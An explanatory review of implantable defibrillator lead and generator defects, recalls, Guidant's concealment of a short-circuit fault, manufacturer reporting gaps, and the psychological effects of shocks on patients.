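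The device had tested the lead the day before and found nothing wrong. The resistance of both coils had been almost constant for at least eight years. Routine tests use a tiny current, which worn insulation can still block, so the fault may appear only under the high voltage of a real shock. Even a successful test shock does not rule out a fault, because the wire moves with the heartbeat, breathing and posture.

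The protection circuit makes sense if a surge would destroy the generator and leave the patient without treatment. But this patient needed the device to try sending the shock by another route. Abbott, which took over St. Jude, has a feature that switches one coil or the generator case out of the circuit and fires again if the current exceeds 60 amperes. US regulators approved the feature in 2013, but the woman's generator came from Medtronic.

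Doctors can also switch off the upper coil in advance. Tsurugi and colleagues recommended this in an earlier review and cite a meta-analysis in which one coil worked about as well as two. In a search of incident reports for the Durata, a closely related lead, 10 of the 11 short circuits that stopped a shock from working were between the two coils. Switching off the upper coil would therefore prevent most of these failures without an operation.

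### Calcium on the Reliance coil

Boston Scientific added a coating to its Reliance leads in 2002 because it expected doctors would one day have to remove them. According to the company's letter to doctors, *Important Medical Device Information* (2025), the coating kept tissue from growing into the shock coil but let fluid through to carry the current. Fierce Biotech's *FDA updates serious recall alert for Boston Scientific implanted defibrillator leads* compares the material to Teflon.

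The coating also let in proteins, minerals and cell debris. In some patients, calcium deposits formed inside it and spread outwards until a hard shell surrounded the coil. The shell contains hydroxyapatite, a mineral found in bone, and insulates the coil. The change usually takes eight years or more to appear.

A calcified lead can still sense the heartbeat, so the device detects VF and fires on time. But the high resistance slows the capacitor's discharge. If the resistance during a shock exceeds 145 ohms, Boston Scientific's generators end the first phase after 20 ms and may omit the second, which reverses the polarity. Without the reversal, a shock needs more energy to stop VF, and the high resistance has already reduced the current reaching the patient.

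Doctors noticed the problem several years before the recall. *High-voltage impedance rise* (Monkhouse, Cambridge and colleagues, 2019) described six patients, all with coated coils, whose shock resistance had risen for no apparent reason. According to *Can lead damage be ruled out using defibrillation threshold testing in patients*, Monkhouse's group suspected that the heart's constant motion had cracked the lead's surface. *High shocking and pacing impedances due to defibrillation lead calcification* later linked calcified Reliance coils to failed defibrillation. Boston Scientific stopped making coated leads in 2021, but it attributes this to a shortage of the material and to better extraction tools, which had made the coating less useful.

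Two things made the defect hard to find. The devices measure shock resistance daily, but the doctor's programmer and the remote system display only the past year, and a rise spread over many years hardly shows on a one-year graph. Studies of lead reliability were also too short. *Transvenous Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillator (ICD) Lead Performance*, a meta-analysis, included 27,479 lead-years for Endotak Reliance leads and found low failure rates in all the lead families that had not been recalled. But most of its studies followed patients for only two or three years on average, and the longest median follow-up was 6.4 years. A defect that appears after eight years could not have had much effect on those results, however many patients the studies included.

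The FDA put the recall of the Reliance 4-Front lead in Class 1, its most serious category, and gave the cause as "component design/selection" (*Class 1 Device Recall RELIANCE 4FRONT*, 2025).

### Sixteen deaths or ten

The FDA's *Update on Alert* reports 386 serious injuries and 16 deaths associated with the coated leads by 24 July 2025. In the Heart Rhythm Society's advisory to doctors, Sachdev, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boston Scientific Advisory regarding the potential for shock coil calcification*, give a figure of ten. Both are correct, because they count different things. A company spokesperson gave MedTech Dive this breakdown:

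| Deaths | Circumstances |
|---|---|
| 10 | Shocks failed to stop a dangerous rhythm, and the lead's resistance had been rising |
| 4 | The patient died in connection with removal of the lead |
| 2 | The company first reported the death, then judged it unrelated |
| 16 | Total reported to the regulator |

The defect is therefore associated with 14 deaths, including the four from removal, since those patients probably would not have had the operation otherwise. The spokesperson added that nobody can confirm that calcification caused any of the deaths. This is fair for individual cases, because some shocks fail even with a good lead. But the total is more likely too low than too high, because few devices are read after death and someone whose shock failed at home may never have been counted.

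The public incident database doesn't give a better figure. Ghazal, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Safety Outcomes of Endotak Reliance Defibrillation Leads*, found 2,378 reports about Reliance leads, including six deaths and 23 failed shocks. Only 57 reports mentioned calcification, and a quarter involved infection, which has little to do with this defect. About 1,000 of the reports date from 2024, so the surge began before the recall, and publicity about the recall can't fully explain it.

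### How many leads will need replacing

A lead with rising resistance will not necessarily fail. Boston Scientific counts a rise as gradual if it begins more than three years after the implant, amounts to at least 20 ohms, and brings a single-coil lead to 90 ohms or a dual-coil lead to 70. The company advises doctors to consider replacing the lead at 150 ohms.

About 6.4% of coated leads will show a gradual rise within ten years, and 8.9% of those will have reached 150 ohms by then. If all 354,000 leads in use followed this pattern, then at ten years

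354,000 × 0.064 ≈ 22,700 leads would show a gradual rise, and

22,700 × 0.089 ≈ 2,000 leads would have reached the replacement threshold.

That is about one lead in 176. The lifetime number will be higher, because resistance keeps rising in some patients. Within seven years of the first sign, 38% of single-coil leads and 18% of dual-coil leads reach 150 ohms. At those rates, the same 22,700 leads would need between 4,100 and 8,600 replacements, though many patients will die of something else first or get a new lead for another reason.

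Boston Scientific puts the risk of death from a failed shock at one in 47,500 leads over ten years, which would be seven or eight deaths for the 354,000 leads. This is an average over all the coated leads, most of which never calcify. For leads with an impedance above 150 ohms, the FDA puts the risk of a failed shock as high as one in ten.

Many patients can reduce their risk by having their device reprogrammed, without an operation. An alert for excessive resistance is 4.5 times as likely when doctors have reversed the shock's polarity, the direction in which its current flows. Boston Scientific therefore recommends the original polarity and maximum energy for every shock once the resistance passes 90 ohms, or 70 ohms for leads with two coils. These are the factory settings, but doctors had changed at least one of them in 35% of the devices in the company's US monitoring network, which made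 those patients less safe.

Test shocks are much less useful. They can crack the calcium shell and lower the resistance, which appears to fix the problem, but in about half of patients the resistance returns to its old level within six months. Sachdev and colleagues advise against such tests, partly because a successful one is weak evidence that the next shock will work.

### Leaving a suspect lead or taking it out

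To extract an old lead, a doctor works a sheath along it and cuts or burns through the scar tissue holding it in place. This can tear the heart or a large vein, and the patient may bleed to death within minutes unless a surgeon opens the chest. In ELECTRa, a European registry of about 3,500 patients, 1.7% had a major complication from the procedure, including 0.5% who died. The risk grows with the age of the lead. Boston Scientific warns that calcium may raise the risk further. A coating meant to make removal easier may therefore have made it more dangerous, although Sachdev and colleagues note that there is little data on this.

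Extracting a recalled Reliance lead with normal readings carries about a 0.5% risk of death, compared with 0.002% over ten years for leaving it in place, by the company's estimate. Removing all 354,000 leads would cause about 1,800 deaths and prevent seven or eight. Even if the company's estimate were a hundred times too low, extraction would still be more than twice as dangerous.

The balance changes once the resistance passes 150 ohms. In the Medtronic database, about a third of ICD patients needed a shock within ten years, or roughly 3% a year. If one shock in ten fails and every failure is fatal, the risk of death is about 0.3% a year, and the cumulative risk exceeds the one-off risk of extraction in less than two years. This estimate overstates the danger, because the device can fire again and some of those rhythms would have stopped by themselves. But it shows why doctors want to replace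 such a lead, especially in a younger patient.

A doctor can replace a lead without extracting the old one. The doctor disconnects the old lead, leaves it in the body, and either puts a new lead beside it or, if the patient doesn't need pacing, implants a subcutaneous device. This avoids the danger of extraction now, but abandoned leads crowd the vein. If the patient later gets an infection, doctors usually have to remove everything, and by then the old lead is harder to extract. Abandoning a lead is therefore a better choice for an 80-year-old than for a 30-year-old.

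Monitoring a lead is also safer when the lead gives more warning before it fails. A calcifying Reliance lead usually gives years of warning. A fracturing Fidelis may give days or only hours, so patients with one need an alert that reaches them at home. An internal short circuit in a Riata may give no warning, so normal daily readings are weak evidence that the lead is safe. For patients with a Riata, switching off the upper coil or using a generator that can reroute a shock may help more than closer monitoring.

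The Heart Rhythm Society and its partners published new general guidance in April 2026, according to Elsevier's press release *New Global Consensus Establishes Blueprint for Holistic Cardiovascular Implantable Electronic Device Lead* (2026). Cha (2026), in *Indications for Cardiac Implantable Electronic Device (CIED) Lead Management and Extraction*, summarises the recommendations in a document from Philips, which sells extraction tools. The ones that bear on recalled leads are:

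| Situation | Recommendation | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Any recalled lead | Tell the patient about the possible fault and the options, and decide together | Strong |
| No urgent need to intervene | Monitor remotely or in person | Strong |
| Lead has malfunctioned | Removal is reasonable, in preference to abandonment, if the benefits outweigh the risks | Moderate |
| Recalled lead still works, but its design poses a future threat | Removal may be considered | Weak |

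The strong recommendations in this table rest on expert opinion, not trials. The public draft of *2026 HRS Expert Consensus Statement Update on Cardiovascular Implantable Electronic Device Lead* (Cha, El-Chami and colleagues, 2025) went further and called for mandatory monitoring of all such devices.

For Reliance leads, the society's July 2025 advice was stricter than the manufacturer's. Boston Scientific left the check-up schedule unchanged, whereas Sachdev and colleagues want patients without remote monitoring seen at least every six months, and every three to six months once the lead's resistance passes 90 ohms, or 70 ohms if the lead has two coils. They also say doctors should "strongly" consider replacing leads whose resistance exceeds 150 ohms. The society updated its advice on these leads in February 2026, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Reprocessed medical devices recalled*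 (2026).

The 2026 guidance also recommends that new ICD patients receive a lead with one shock coil to help prevent the dilemma, since it is easier to extract than a lead with two. A single coil also rules out a short circuit between coils. In the coated Reliance leads, however, the single-coil versions reached the replacement threshold about twice as often as the two-coil versions.

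## Generator defects and who was told about them

Replacing a faulty generator is much safer than extracting an old lead, because no scar tissue ties the generator to the heart. But the operation still occasionally kills a patient. A manufacturer that finds a rare fault can argue for saying nothing, because a warning may lead patients to choose surgery that is riskier than the fault.

### The short circuit in the Prizm 2 DR

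Guidant, the second-largest US maker of heart devices in 2005, made a defibrillator called the Ventak Prizm 2 DR in which a wire ran close to a metal tube of opposite polarity. If the wire's insulation broke down and the adhesive between the wire and the tube was uneven, the current of a shock could jump between them instead of reaching the heart. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' *Guidant Model 1861 Ventak Prizm 2 DR, Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillators* (2005) warned VA hospitals that neither routine checks nor a successful test shock could predict the failure.

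Joshua Oukrop, a student with a severe inherited disease of the heart muscle, received a Prizm 2 DR for primary prevention in October 2001. Checks every three months found no problem. On 14 March 2005, aged 21, he died suddenly on holiday in Utah. Guidant examined the device and found that it had short-circuited.

His doctors, Barry Maron and Robert Hauser, met Guidant executives that May and learned that the company had known of the fault for three years. It had already recorded 25 similar failures. Maron (2006), in *Need for Reform in the Medical Device (Implantable Defibrillator) Industry*, told a US Senate committee that the executives thought it right to keep this from doctors and patients. When they asked for his opinion, he called the decision "the biggest mistake you could ever make."

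The two doctors urged Guidant to warn others, but it refused. It wrote to doctors only in late May, as The New York Times was preparing an article about the case. In June it recalled about 29,000 defibrillators of three models.

The dates below come mainly from *Report of the Independent Panel of Guidant Corporation* (Myerburg, Apostolakis and colleagues, 2006), which Guidant commissioned, and from the Justice Department's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Charged in Failure to Report Defibrillator Safety Problems*.

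| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2002 | Guidant changes how it makes the device to stop the short circuits |
| May 2002 | Engineers begin to track the failures formally |
| November 2002 | Guidant makes a second change, because the first was not enough |
| April 2003 | Engineers close the formal tracking |
| August 2003 | Guidant tells the FDA that the changes did not affect safety |
| March 2004 | The division's chief medical officer hears of the failures by chance, from a sales representative at a conference |
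| November 2004 | Engineers reopen the tracking after 21 failures |
| March 2005 | Oukrop dies |
| May 2005 | The division's senior officers meet to discuss the fault, just before the newspaper article |

### Why no one inside the company raised the alarm

Guidant's heart-rhythm division told doctors about a fault only if a device performed worse than the company had predicted or if the company had advice that would improve patients' outcomes. The prediction already allowed for some random failures, so a rare fault could kill people without triggering a warning as long as total failures stayed within the predicted number.

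Engineers also made most of the decisions. One engineer chose not to reopen the tracking because Guidant had already fixed the problem in new devices, although thousands of patients still had old ones. No doctor in the division had patient safety as their main job. When Myerburg and colleagues asked where the engineers got medical advice, the engineers named a consultant on trial design, a medical officer who saw his job as educating doctors, and a veterinarian.

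The FDA also missed chances to act. Maron testified that Guidant had not informed the government, but Myerburg and colleagues found that it had reported the individual failures as the rules required. Both accounts are partly true, because the FDA received the reports but also received a false explanation of why the design had changed.

In February 2005, the company's annual report to the FDA showed that some devices were short-circuiting. The agency did not publish this because it treats such reports as confidential, according to *F.D.A. Had Report of Short Circuit in Heart Devices* (Meier, 2005). On 10 May it received two more reports, one about Oukrop and the other about a patient whom rescuers had revived from a cardiac arrest about two weeks before Oukrop died. The FDA began to look into the company's handling of the fault two weeks after receiving these reports, following the newspaper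 article (Meier, 2005, *New Report of Problems at Guidant*).

### Whether silence protected patients

Guidant defended its silence by arguing that surgery to replace the devices was riskier than the fault. There was some evidence that warnings lead to too much surgery. In February 2005, Medtronic told doctors that one of its batteries could drain too fast, which might affect 0.2% to 1.5% of the devices. *Citing Flaws, Maker Recalls Heart Devices* (Meier, 2005) reported that 15% of the 87,000 patients had received a replacement by June.

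The known figures also supported leaving most Prizm devices in place. By July 2005, Guidant had acknowledged one death and three cases in which a patient needed an external defibrillator. One of Guidant's medical advisers thought those three cases should count as deaths, which would make four deaths among the 24,000 to 37,000 devices in use, or at most 0.017%. Medtronic later estimated the risk of death from replacing a generator as a precaution at 0.032% to 0.043%.

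This comparison is rough, because Guidant may not have heard about every death. If it had heard of only a quarter to a half of the failures that could have killed someone, the two risks would have been about equal. Individual patients' risks also differed widely from the average. The VA advised doctors to consider replacing the device in patients who had frequent shocks or depended completely on it for pacing, and Maron and Hauser said they would quickly have replaced Oukrop's device. A doctor could make that choice only after hearing about the fault.

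The argument about surgery doesn't apply to devices that hadn't yet been implanted. After the first manufacturing change, doctors implanted about 4,000 more of the old devices. Guidant had shipped some 1,300 of these from its own stock, and the rest were with its sales staff or in hospitals. Exchanging them for corrected ones before surgery would have put no patient at risk.

Guidant made a similar choice about a short circuit in its Contak Renewal models. In August 2004, it stopped shipping the faulty version from the factory but left 283 devices in the field and 85 more on consignment for doctors to implant. In January 2005, a company committee noted that by the time the statistics were certain, most or all of the old devices would be in patients, "making the issue of pre-implant recall moot." That month the company also drafted a letter telling doctors about the flaw and stating that it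 had withdrawn the unimplanted devices, but according to Kensik (2006), it never sent the letter.

Fogoros made the strongest case against Guidant's policy in an internal memo written shortly before the newspaper article. According to Medical Device Daily, Fogoros believed that the company had acted in patients' best interests but had broken a "sacred obligation" by substituting its own medical judgment for other people's.

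### The conviction and the inquiry

Guidant, by then part of Boston Scientific, pleaded guilty in April 2010 to making a false statement to the FDA about the Prizm 2 DR and failing to tell the agency about a correction to the Renewal, according to the Justice Department's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Pleads Guilty for Not Reporting Defibrillator Safety Problems*. The judge rejected the first plea agreement. In 2011, he fined the company $254 million, ordered it to forfeit another $42 million, and put it on probation for three years with unannounced inspections of its records.

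The Justice Department's *Medical Device Manufacturer Guidant Sentenced for Failure to Report Defibrillator Safety Problems* states that three patients had died before Guidant publicly disclosed the defect. Sales representatives had been telling doctors, on the company's advice, that "nothing was broken" with the Renewal. Guidant admitted two crimes, both concerning what it told the regulator. Keeping the defect from doctors and patients was not itself one of them, although New York's attorney general sued the company for fraud over it (FDAnews' *Spitzer Alleges Guidant Concealed ICD Design Flaw Information*). Maron asked the Senate to make it a crime to knowingly sell a defective defibrillator, under a law narrow enough to exempt companies whose products fail at random.

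Myerburg and colleagues opposed requiring a minimum number of failures before a company considers a warning. They thought one event should be enough to trigger a review if it could kill or seriously injure a patient, had a known or suspected cause, and was likely to happen to others. Independent experts would then advise on whom to tell. They also recommended that the company make an in-house doctor responsible for patient safety and consider retrieving unimplanted devices once it had fixed a life-threatening fault.

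### Medtronic's truncated shocks

A generator can also fail because of a circuit meant to protect it. The Japanese woman with the worn Riata lead got no effective shock because her generator's short-circuit protection cut each one off. In some Medtronic generators, the same kind of protection cut off shocks even when the lead was intact.

A fault that Medtronic announced in 2022 reduced the shock to about 32 joules by cutting short its second phase. A separate fault, announced in 2023, cut off the first phase and reduced the shock to between 0 and 12 joules. This second fault arose at the glassed feedthrough, a glass seal where wires leave the generator's case.

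The second fault led to the larger recall, which covered 348,616 devices in the United States, according to DAIC's *Medtronic Recalls ICDs and CRT-Ds for Risk of Low or No Energy* (2023), which reproduces the FDA's notice. Medtronic had reports of 28 incidents and 22 injuries, but no deaths. That is about one incident for every 12,000 devices, although most had probably never needed to give a shock.

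*Failure to defibrillate or cardiovert due to premature truncation of biphasic shocks* (Hauser, Kapphahn-Bergs and colleagues, 2024) searched the FDA's public incident database for both faults and added data from Medtronic. It left out cases in which a lead had failed.

| | First phase cut (2023 fault) | Second phase cut (2022 fault) | Both phases cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices that delivered truncated shocks | 27 | 103 | 2 |
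| VF patients whom the truncated shock did not defibrillate | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Estimated share of devices affected | 0.008–0.009% | about 0.11% | not estimated |

Of the 54 patients in VF, the truncated shock failed to defibrillate 21 (39%). Most of them still survived, because a later shock worked or the VF stopped by itself. One needed an external defibrillator, two died of causes the researchers judged unrelated, and the outcome for one is unknown. Truncated shocks worked better against VT, ending it in 79% of patients, nearly always with the stronger, 32-joule shock.

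The 39% probably overstates how often a truncated shock fails, because doctors are more likely to investigate and report a shock that didn't work. Some full-strength shocks fail too. But the database also omits people who died at home and whose devices nobody read.

### Reprogramming instead of replacing

Doctors could correct both faults without surgery. Medtronic released new software for the 2022 fault. The 2023 fault was more likely when the current first flowed from the generator's case and the upper coil to the coil in the ventricle (AX>B), so Medtronic asked doctors to set every shock to the reverse direction (B>AX). Patients who had needed shocks before, and whose first shock was set to AX>B, had priority.

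Medtronic advised against replacing any device as a precaution, and the risk estimates support this. The company put the chance of the 2023 fault at 0.002% over five years once a doctor had corrected the direction of the shock. Even if every such failure killed the patient, replacement would be at least 16 times as dangerous. Hauser and colleagues' estimate, which was not limited to corrected devices, is about four times as high but still well below the risk of surgery.

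A manufacturer's advice on reprogramming a defibrillator can be wrong. In 2005, Guidant found a software fault that could leave some of its defibrillators stuck in the middle of a task. One of the settings it recommended in response could make the problem worse, and the company had to issue a second, more serious recall. Patients whose devices are reprogrammed instead of surgically replaced depend on the manufacturer having understood the fault.

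Daniel Kramer, a cardiologist at Harvard, and Hauser raised a related concern about the Medtronic recalls in the New England Journal of Medicine. Doctors were still implanting the recalled models, and Kramer and Hauser objected that this decision rested mainly on the manufacturer's analysis of data that few others could see. According to RAPS's *Experts call for data transparency with recalled medical devices*, they wanted Medtronic to give an academic centre its complete tracking and remote-monitoring data, so that independent researchers could check the failure rates and whether the direction of the current mattered to patients. Until then, they wrote, doctors who used a recalled model should tell the patient about the recall and explain why they preferred it.

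When the FDA classified the recall, Medtronic (2023) stressed that it had acted voluntarily, had given doctors comprehensive advice, and knew of no deaths or permanent harm. This reasonably answers the charge of secrecy, since Medtronic did warn doctors, unlike Guidant in 2002, but it doesn't meet the request for independent analysis, because the count of deaths comes from Medtronic itself.

Kramer and Hauser's point is strongest for new patients. The danger of surgery is a good reason to leave a recalled generator in someone's chest, but a person who has not yet had the operation can get another make at no extra surgical risk. The other make may not be safer, though. *Reliability and longevity of implantable defibrillators* counted 6,808 generator malfunctions and found large differences in reliability between manufacturers. Abbott's devices accounted for 59% of the malfunctions and Medtronic's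 for 5%. These are shares of the total, not failure rates. Even so, a doctor who avoids one recalled model could easily choose a device more likely to fail in some other way.

### A backup mode that shocks above 146 bpm

Some generators switch to simpler settings when they detect a problem in their own operation. Medical Xpress' *Without appropriate technical updates, patients are at risk of inappropriate shocks* (2022) describes a woman in Virginia who went to an emergency department after her Abbott defibrillator shocked her twice without warning. She felt well, and her pulse and blood pressure were normal.

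The cause goes back to August 2016, when the investment firm Muddy Waters published a report claiming that attackers could reach St. Jude's implants through the radio unit that patients keep at home. To fix the problem, the company, now part of Abbott, sent new software remotely to nearly all the home units in use. The implants also needed an update, but that required a three-minute visit to a clinic, and only 24% of eligible devices had received it. No attack was known to have harmed anyone, so many doctors probably saw no hurry. The update also permanently damaged about one device in 33,000.

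The woman's home unit had the new software, but her implant did not. This combination is the one most likely to overload the implant's queue of radio events, and almost three quarters of the affected Abbott defibrillators had it. Her case unfolded in four steps:

1. The home unit connected to the implant and disconnected several times within a short period.
2. The implant treated the repeated connections as a possible cyberattack and switched to backup mode.
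3. In backup mode, it delivered a shock for any rhythm above 146 bpm.
4. Her atrial fibrillation, which had driven her ventricles above 150 bpm before, probably did so again, and the device fired.

The last step is an inference, because the device stores no heart tracings in backup mode. Her doctors restored her settings, updated the implant and sent her home. Qian, Channels and colleagues first reported the case in *Radiofrequency remote monitor software patch update without cybersecurity implantable cardioverter-defibrillator firmware update*, and one of them worked for Abbott.

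The backup mode makes sense if the only serious mistake is a missed shock. A device that may have lost its settings can't rely on a stored rate for its patient's VT, so a low limit will catch more of the possible rhythms. For someone with a slow VT and no atrial fibrillation, 146 bpm might be a good choice. But it is about 40 bpm below the slowest rate that the heart-rhythm societies recommend treating in primary prevention, and many people exceed it during exercise. A patient with fast atrial fibrillation could get repeated shocks.

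No single rate limit is safe for everyone. Raising the backup limit to 200 bpm would have spared this woman, but would leave someone with a VT of 170 bpm untreated. A better fallback might use a second set of limits that the doctor chooses for the patient at the implant and nobody can change by radio. This would not help if the memory were damaged, so the device would still need a general setting as a last resort.

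The trigger was also poorly chosen, because repeated radio connections give no information about the heart, and a device can refuse further connections without changing how it decides to shock. The half-finished security update therefore harmed a patient, although no attack was known to have harmed one.

### What manufacturers must report, and what the reports miss

US manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the FDA, generally within 30 days of learning of them. They have ten days to report a correction made to reduce a risk to health. In the European Union, a regulation that took effect in May 2021 tightened monitoring of implants already on sale, according to *Clinical significance of field safety notices concerning implantable pacemakers and defibrillators* (Ren, Baruffini and colleagues, 2026).

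Manufacturers also publish performance reports, which give doctors much more information than Guidant's customers had. *Pacemakers by Guidant Have Flaw* (Meier, 2005) reported that detailed failure data went to the FDA in annual reports that the agency kept confidential. Boston Scientific's *Rhythm Management Product Performance Report* (2026) now lists malfunctions worldwide by cause, notes which compromised treatment, and estimates how long each US model lasts.

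These sources still leave large gaps:

| Source | What it misses |
|---|---|
| Incident reports to the FDA | Failures that nobody recognises or passes on |
| Notices of corrections | Safety fixes that a manufacturer presents as routine improvements, as Guidant did |
| Public performance reports | Malfunctions in generators that nobody returns to the manufacturer |

Boston Scientific counts a generator malfunction only if its laboratory confirms it in a returned device. It adjusts its figures for unreported patient deaths but not for malfunctions, because nobody knows how many malfunctions go unreported. Myerburg and colleagues pointed out that the patient owns the device, so a manufacturer has no right to retrieve it, and that requiring its return after death would take a new law.

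The definition of a malfunction also excludes some deaths. Boston Scientific counts a generator as malfunctioning if it operates outside its specified limits. A device that misses VF because of its detection rules may be working as specified, so a performance report can show an excellent record for a model that sometimes fails to treat a fatal arrhythmia. The report also omits models with fewer than 500 devices still active in the United States and leads that regulators first approved 20 or more years ago. A fault that emerges as slowly as the calcium on the Reliance coils could therefore be discovered after the company has stopped publishing figures for the lead.

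Boston Scientific's rules for warning doctors have changed less than the data it publishes. The company promises to contact doctors directly when a product performs worse than expected, or when action could improve patients' outcomes. Guidant used almost the same two criteria in 2005. Boston Scientific also says in the report that after it improves a product, it may continue to distribute devices made without the improvement if they meet its reliability standards.

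## What patients report about living with the device

People who are awake when an ICD fires describe the shock in violent terms. For *Living with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy and an implantable defibrillator* (2017), Magnusson, Jonsson and colleagues interviewed 26 Swedes with an ICD and an inherited thickening of the heart muscle. Eleven had received at least one shock, in most cases an inappropriate one. They compared it to a blow from a stone or a shot from a revolver, and one remembered jumping a foot. Another called it "damn nasty" but said it left no pain. By contrast, patients whose device had treated a real arrhythmia typically fainted first and felt almost normal soon after the shock.

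Marcus, Chan and Redberg (2011), in *Recollection of pain due to inappropriate versus appropriate implantable cardioverter‐defibrillator shocks*, asked patients to rate the pain of their shocks from 0 to 10, where 10 was the worst pain of their lives. The median was 9 among the 17 patients who had received an inappropriate shock and 4 among the 18 who had received only appropriate ones. Fainting probably explains much of this difference in how people remember the pain. Of all 100 patients interviewed, including those who had never had a shock, 18 had considered having the device switched off.

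### What people stop doing after a shock

A shock often has no obvious cause, so patients look for one. Kuntz, a psychologist, describes a 51-year-old man who had lived with the device for more than two years before it first shocked him. He was watching his football team lose on television at the time. He blamed his anger, and also suspected that changing channels with the remote control had set off the shock.

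A mistaken belief about a remote control does little harm, but patients who blame exercise for a shock may stop exercising. In a lecture reported in UAMS's *Cardiac Device Patients’ Fears of Being Shocked Can Prevent Full Recovery* (2021), the psychologist Samuel Sears described how a specific fear such as "I'm afraid of exercise" can grow into the belief that "There's nothing safe I can do."

*Perceptions and experiences of patients living with implantable cardioverter defibrillators* (Ooi, He and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 39 studies of patients' worries. In one US study of 120 patients, 40% were anxious about lifting things, 19% about sexual activity and 14% about driving. Patients in another study wanted to know whether a shock from the device could reach their partner during sex. The worry about driving is partly practical. Patients can be banned from driving after a treated arrhythmia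 because they might faint at the wheel, and some need to drive for work.

Shocks may also disturb sleep. In *The Influence of Antiarrhythmic Device Intervention on Biopsychosocial Functioning and Anxiety*, Karczewska and Młynarska (2021) followed 158 patients for six months after the implant, and 28 had a shock in that time. Those with more shocks reported more insomnia. After a series of shocks, one of the Swedish patients used to wake at night and jump out of bed, but this later stopped.

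Magnusson and colleagues report that some relatives became overprotective after seeing a shock, and that a four-year-old girl avoided touching her father for a while. One woman hid her worries from her husband and son so that they wouldn't keep calling to ask how she was.

Motion sensors in the devices show that patients move less after a shock. *Defibrillator shocks and their impact on objective and subjective patient outcomes* (Sears, Rosman and colleagues, 2018) analysed PainFree SST, a Medtronic-funded trial that followed 2,770 patients for about 22 months. The average patient was active for 185 minutes a day. Activity fell by 24 minutes a day after a shock and took about 90 days to recover.

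After pacing, activity fell by only 6 minutes a day, or about 41 minutes a week. Christof found a similar drop of 37 minutes a week after an appropriate treatment, so Christof's smaller figure may mostly reflect pacing. Recovery from an actual shock seems to take months.

### How common distress is

In *Burden of mood symptoms and disorders in implantable cardioverter defibrillator patients* (2023), Ghezzi, Sharman and colleagues pooled 109 studies with 39,954 patients. They counted a patient as having a condition, such as post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), if the patient had a diagnosis or a questionnaire score that passed the usual cut-off for clinically relevant symptoms.

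| Condition | First five months | After more than a year | Any time after implant (95% interval) | General population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | 32% | 22% | 22.6% (18.3–26.9) | 7% |
| Depression | 23% | 14% | 15.4% (11.9–18.9) | 13% |
| PTSD | not estimated | 12% | 12.4% (6.9–18.0) | 1–2% |

The results vary a lot with the patients and the questionnaire. *Fear of COVID-19 Predicts Depression, Anxiety and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorders* found anxiety in 9% of 363 ICD patients, depression in 11% and PTSD in 13%. Huntelaar, van der Lingen and colleagues (2026), in *Device-related events do not alter long-term psychological distress*, tested 178 patients in Amsterdam the day before the operation. They found anxiety in 31% (cut-off of 8 on the Beck Anxiety Inventory) and depressive symptoms in 35% (cut-off of 14 on the Inventory of Depressive Symptomatology). Ghezzi and colleagues rate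 the certainty of their estimates as low.

These rates do not show that the device causes the distress. Ghezzi and colleagues found no significant difference in anxiety or depression between ICD patients and heart patients without one. They also cite a PTSD rate of 12% after heart attacks and similar events, which matches the rate in ICD patients. None of their studies measured PTSD before the implant, so nobody knows how many of the patients with PTSD already had it.

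Pacemaker patients are another comparison, because they also have an implant but never receive a shock from it. Özmen, Altunkaya and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluatıon of Depressıon and Anxıety Status in Patıents After Cardıac Devıce Implantatıon*, found anxiety in 39% of ICD patients and 26% of pacemaker patients, and depression in 39% of ICD patients and 19% of pacemaker patients. The threat of a shock could explain the differences, but so could more severe heart disease in the ICD group.

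Controlled studies suggest that the average effect on quality of life is small. *Quality of Life in Patients with an Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator* (Tomzik, Koltermann and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 15 of them, including five randomised trials. Quality of life was similar with and without an ICD in nine studies, better with one in three and worse in three. However, an average can hide serious harm to the few patients who receive many shocks, and general questionnaires can miss a fear of shocks. In PainFree SST, patients' answers about mobility, self-care and usual activities did not change after a shock, although sensors showed they were moving less.

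Distress seems to decline with time, though probably not by much. Among patients in Amsterdam, anxiety, depression and fear of shocks all fell over two years. But people are often nervous the day before an operation, so some of the fall in anxiety would probably have happened anyway. Ghezzi and colleagues also found that symptoms of anxiety and depression declined slightly after the implant.

### Whether shocks cause the distress

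Patients who have had a shock are more often anxious or depressed than those who have not. Ghezzi and colleagues found an odds ratio of 3.92 for anxiety (95% interval 1.67 to 9.19) and 1.87 for depression (1.34 to 2.59). If 20% of patients without shocks were anxious, an odds ratio of 3.92 would imply that about 49% of those with shocks were. But the anxiety figure comes from only five studies, and its interval is wide.

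Some of these patients may have been distressed before the shock. In an Amsterdam study, 46% of the patients who later had a complication, pacing or a shock had depressive symptoms before the implant, compared with 30% of the others. Distress at the start predicted distress two years later, but these events did not. At most 24 patients had a shock and only nine had more than one, so the study is weak evidence about repeated shocks.

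PainFree SST is more informative because 308 of its patients had shocks. Before their first shock, these patients were about as active, healthy and afraid of shocks as the rest. Sears and colleagues measured fear with the Florida Shock Anxiety Scale, which has ten questions and runs from 10 to 50. The average score at the start was 16.6. The health score is each patient's rating of their own health out of 100.

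| Shocks received | Daily activity | Health score | Shock anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | −21 minutes | −2.1 | +3.3 |
| Two to five | −27 minutes | −4.3 | +2.4 |
| More than five | −34 minutes | −6.4 | +5.3 |
| Appropriate | −25 minutes | −3.9 | +3.3 |
| Inappropriate | −20 minutes | −0.9 | +1.1 |

Since the two groups started out alike, the shocks, or the arrhythmias that triggered them, probably caused most of the change. The average effect was modest. Anxiety rose by 3.2 points after any shock, less than half the normal spread between patients, and was still 1.9 points higher more than six months later.

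Distress generally rises with the number of shocks, but studies differ on how many it takes. *Effects of implantable cardioverter/defibrillator shock and antitachycardia pacing on anxiety* (Perini, Kutyifa and colleagues, 2017) found more anxiety among MADIT-RIT patients with two or more shocks, although only about 15 patients had that many of either kind. *Psychosocial symptoms of ventricular arrhythmias* reports that in CIDS, a Canadian trial, quality of life was worse only after five or more shocks. The same review notes that a worsening heart can cause both the shocks and the poorer quality of life.

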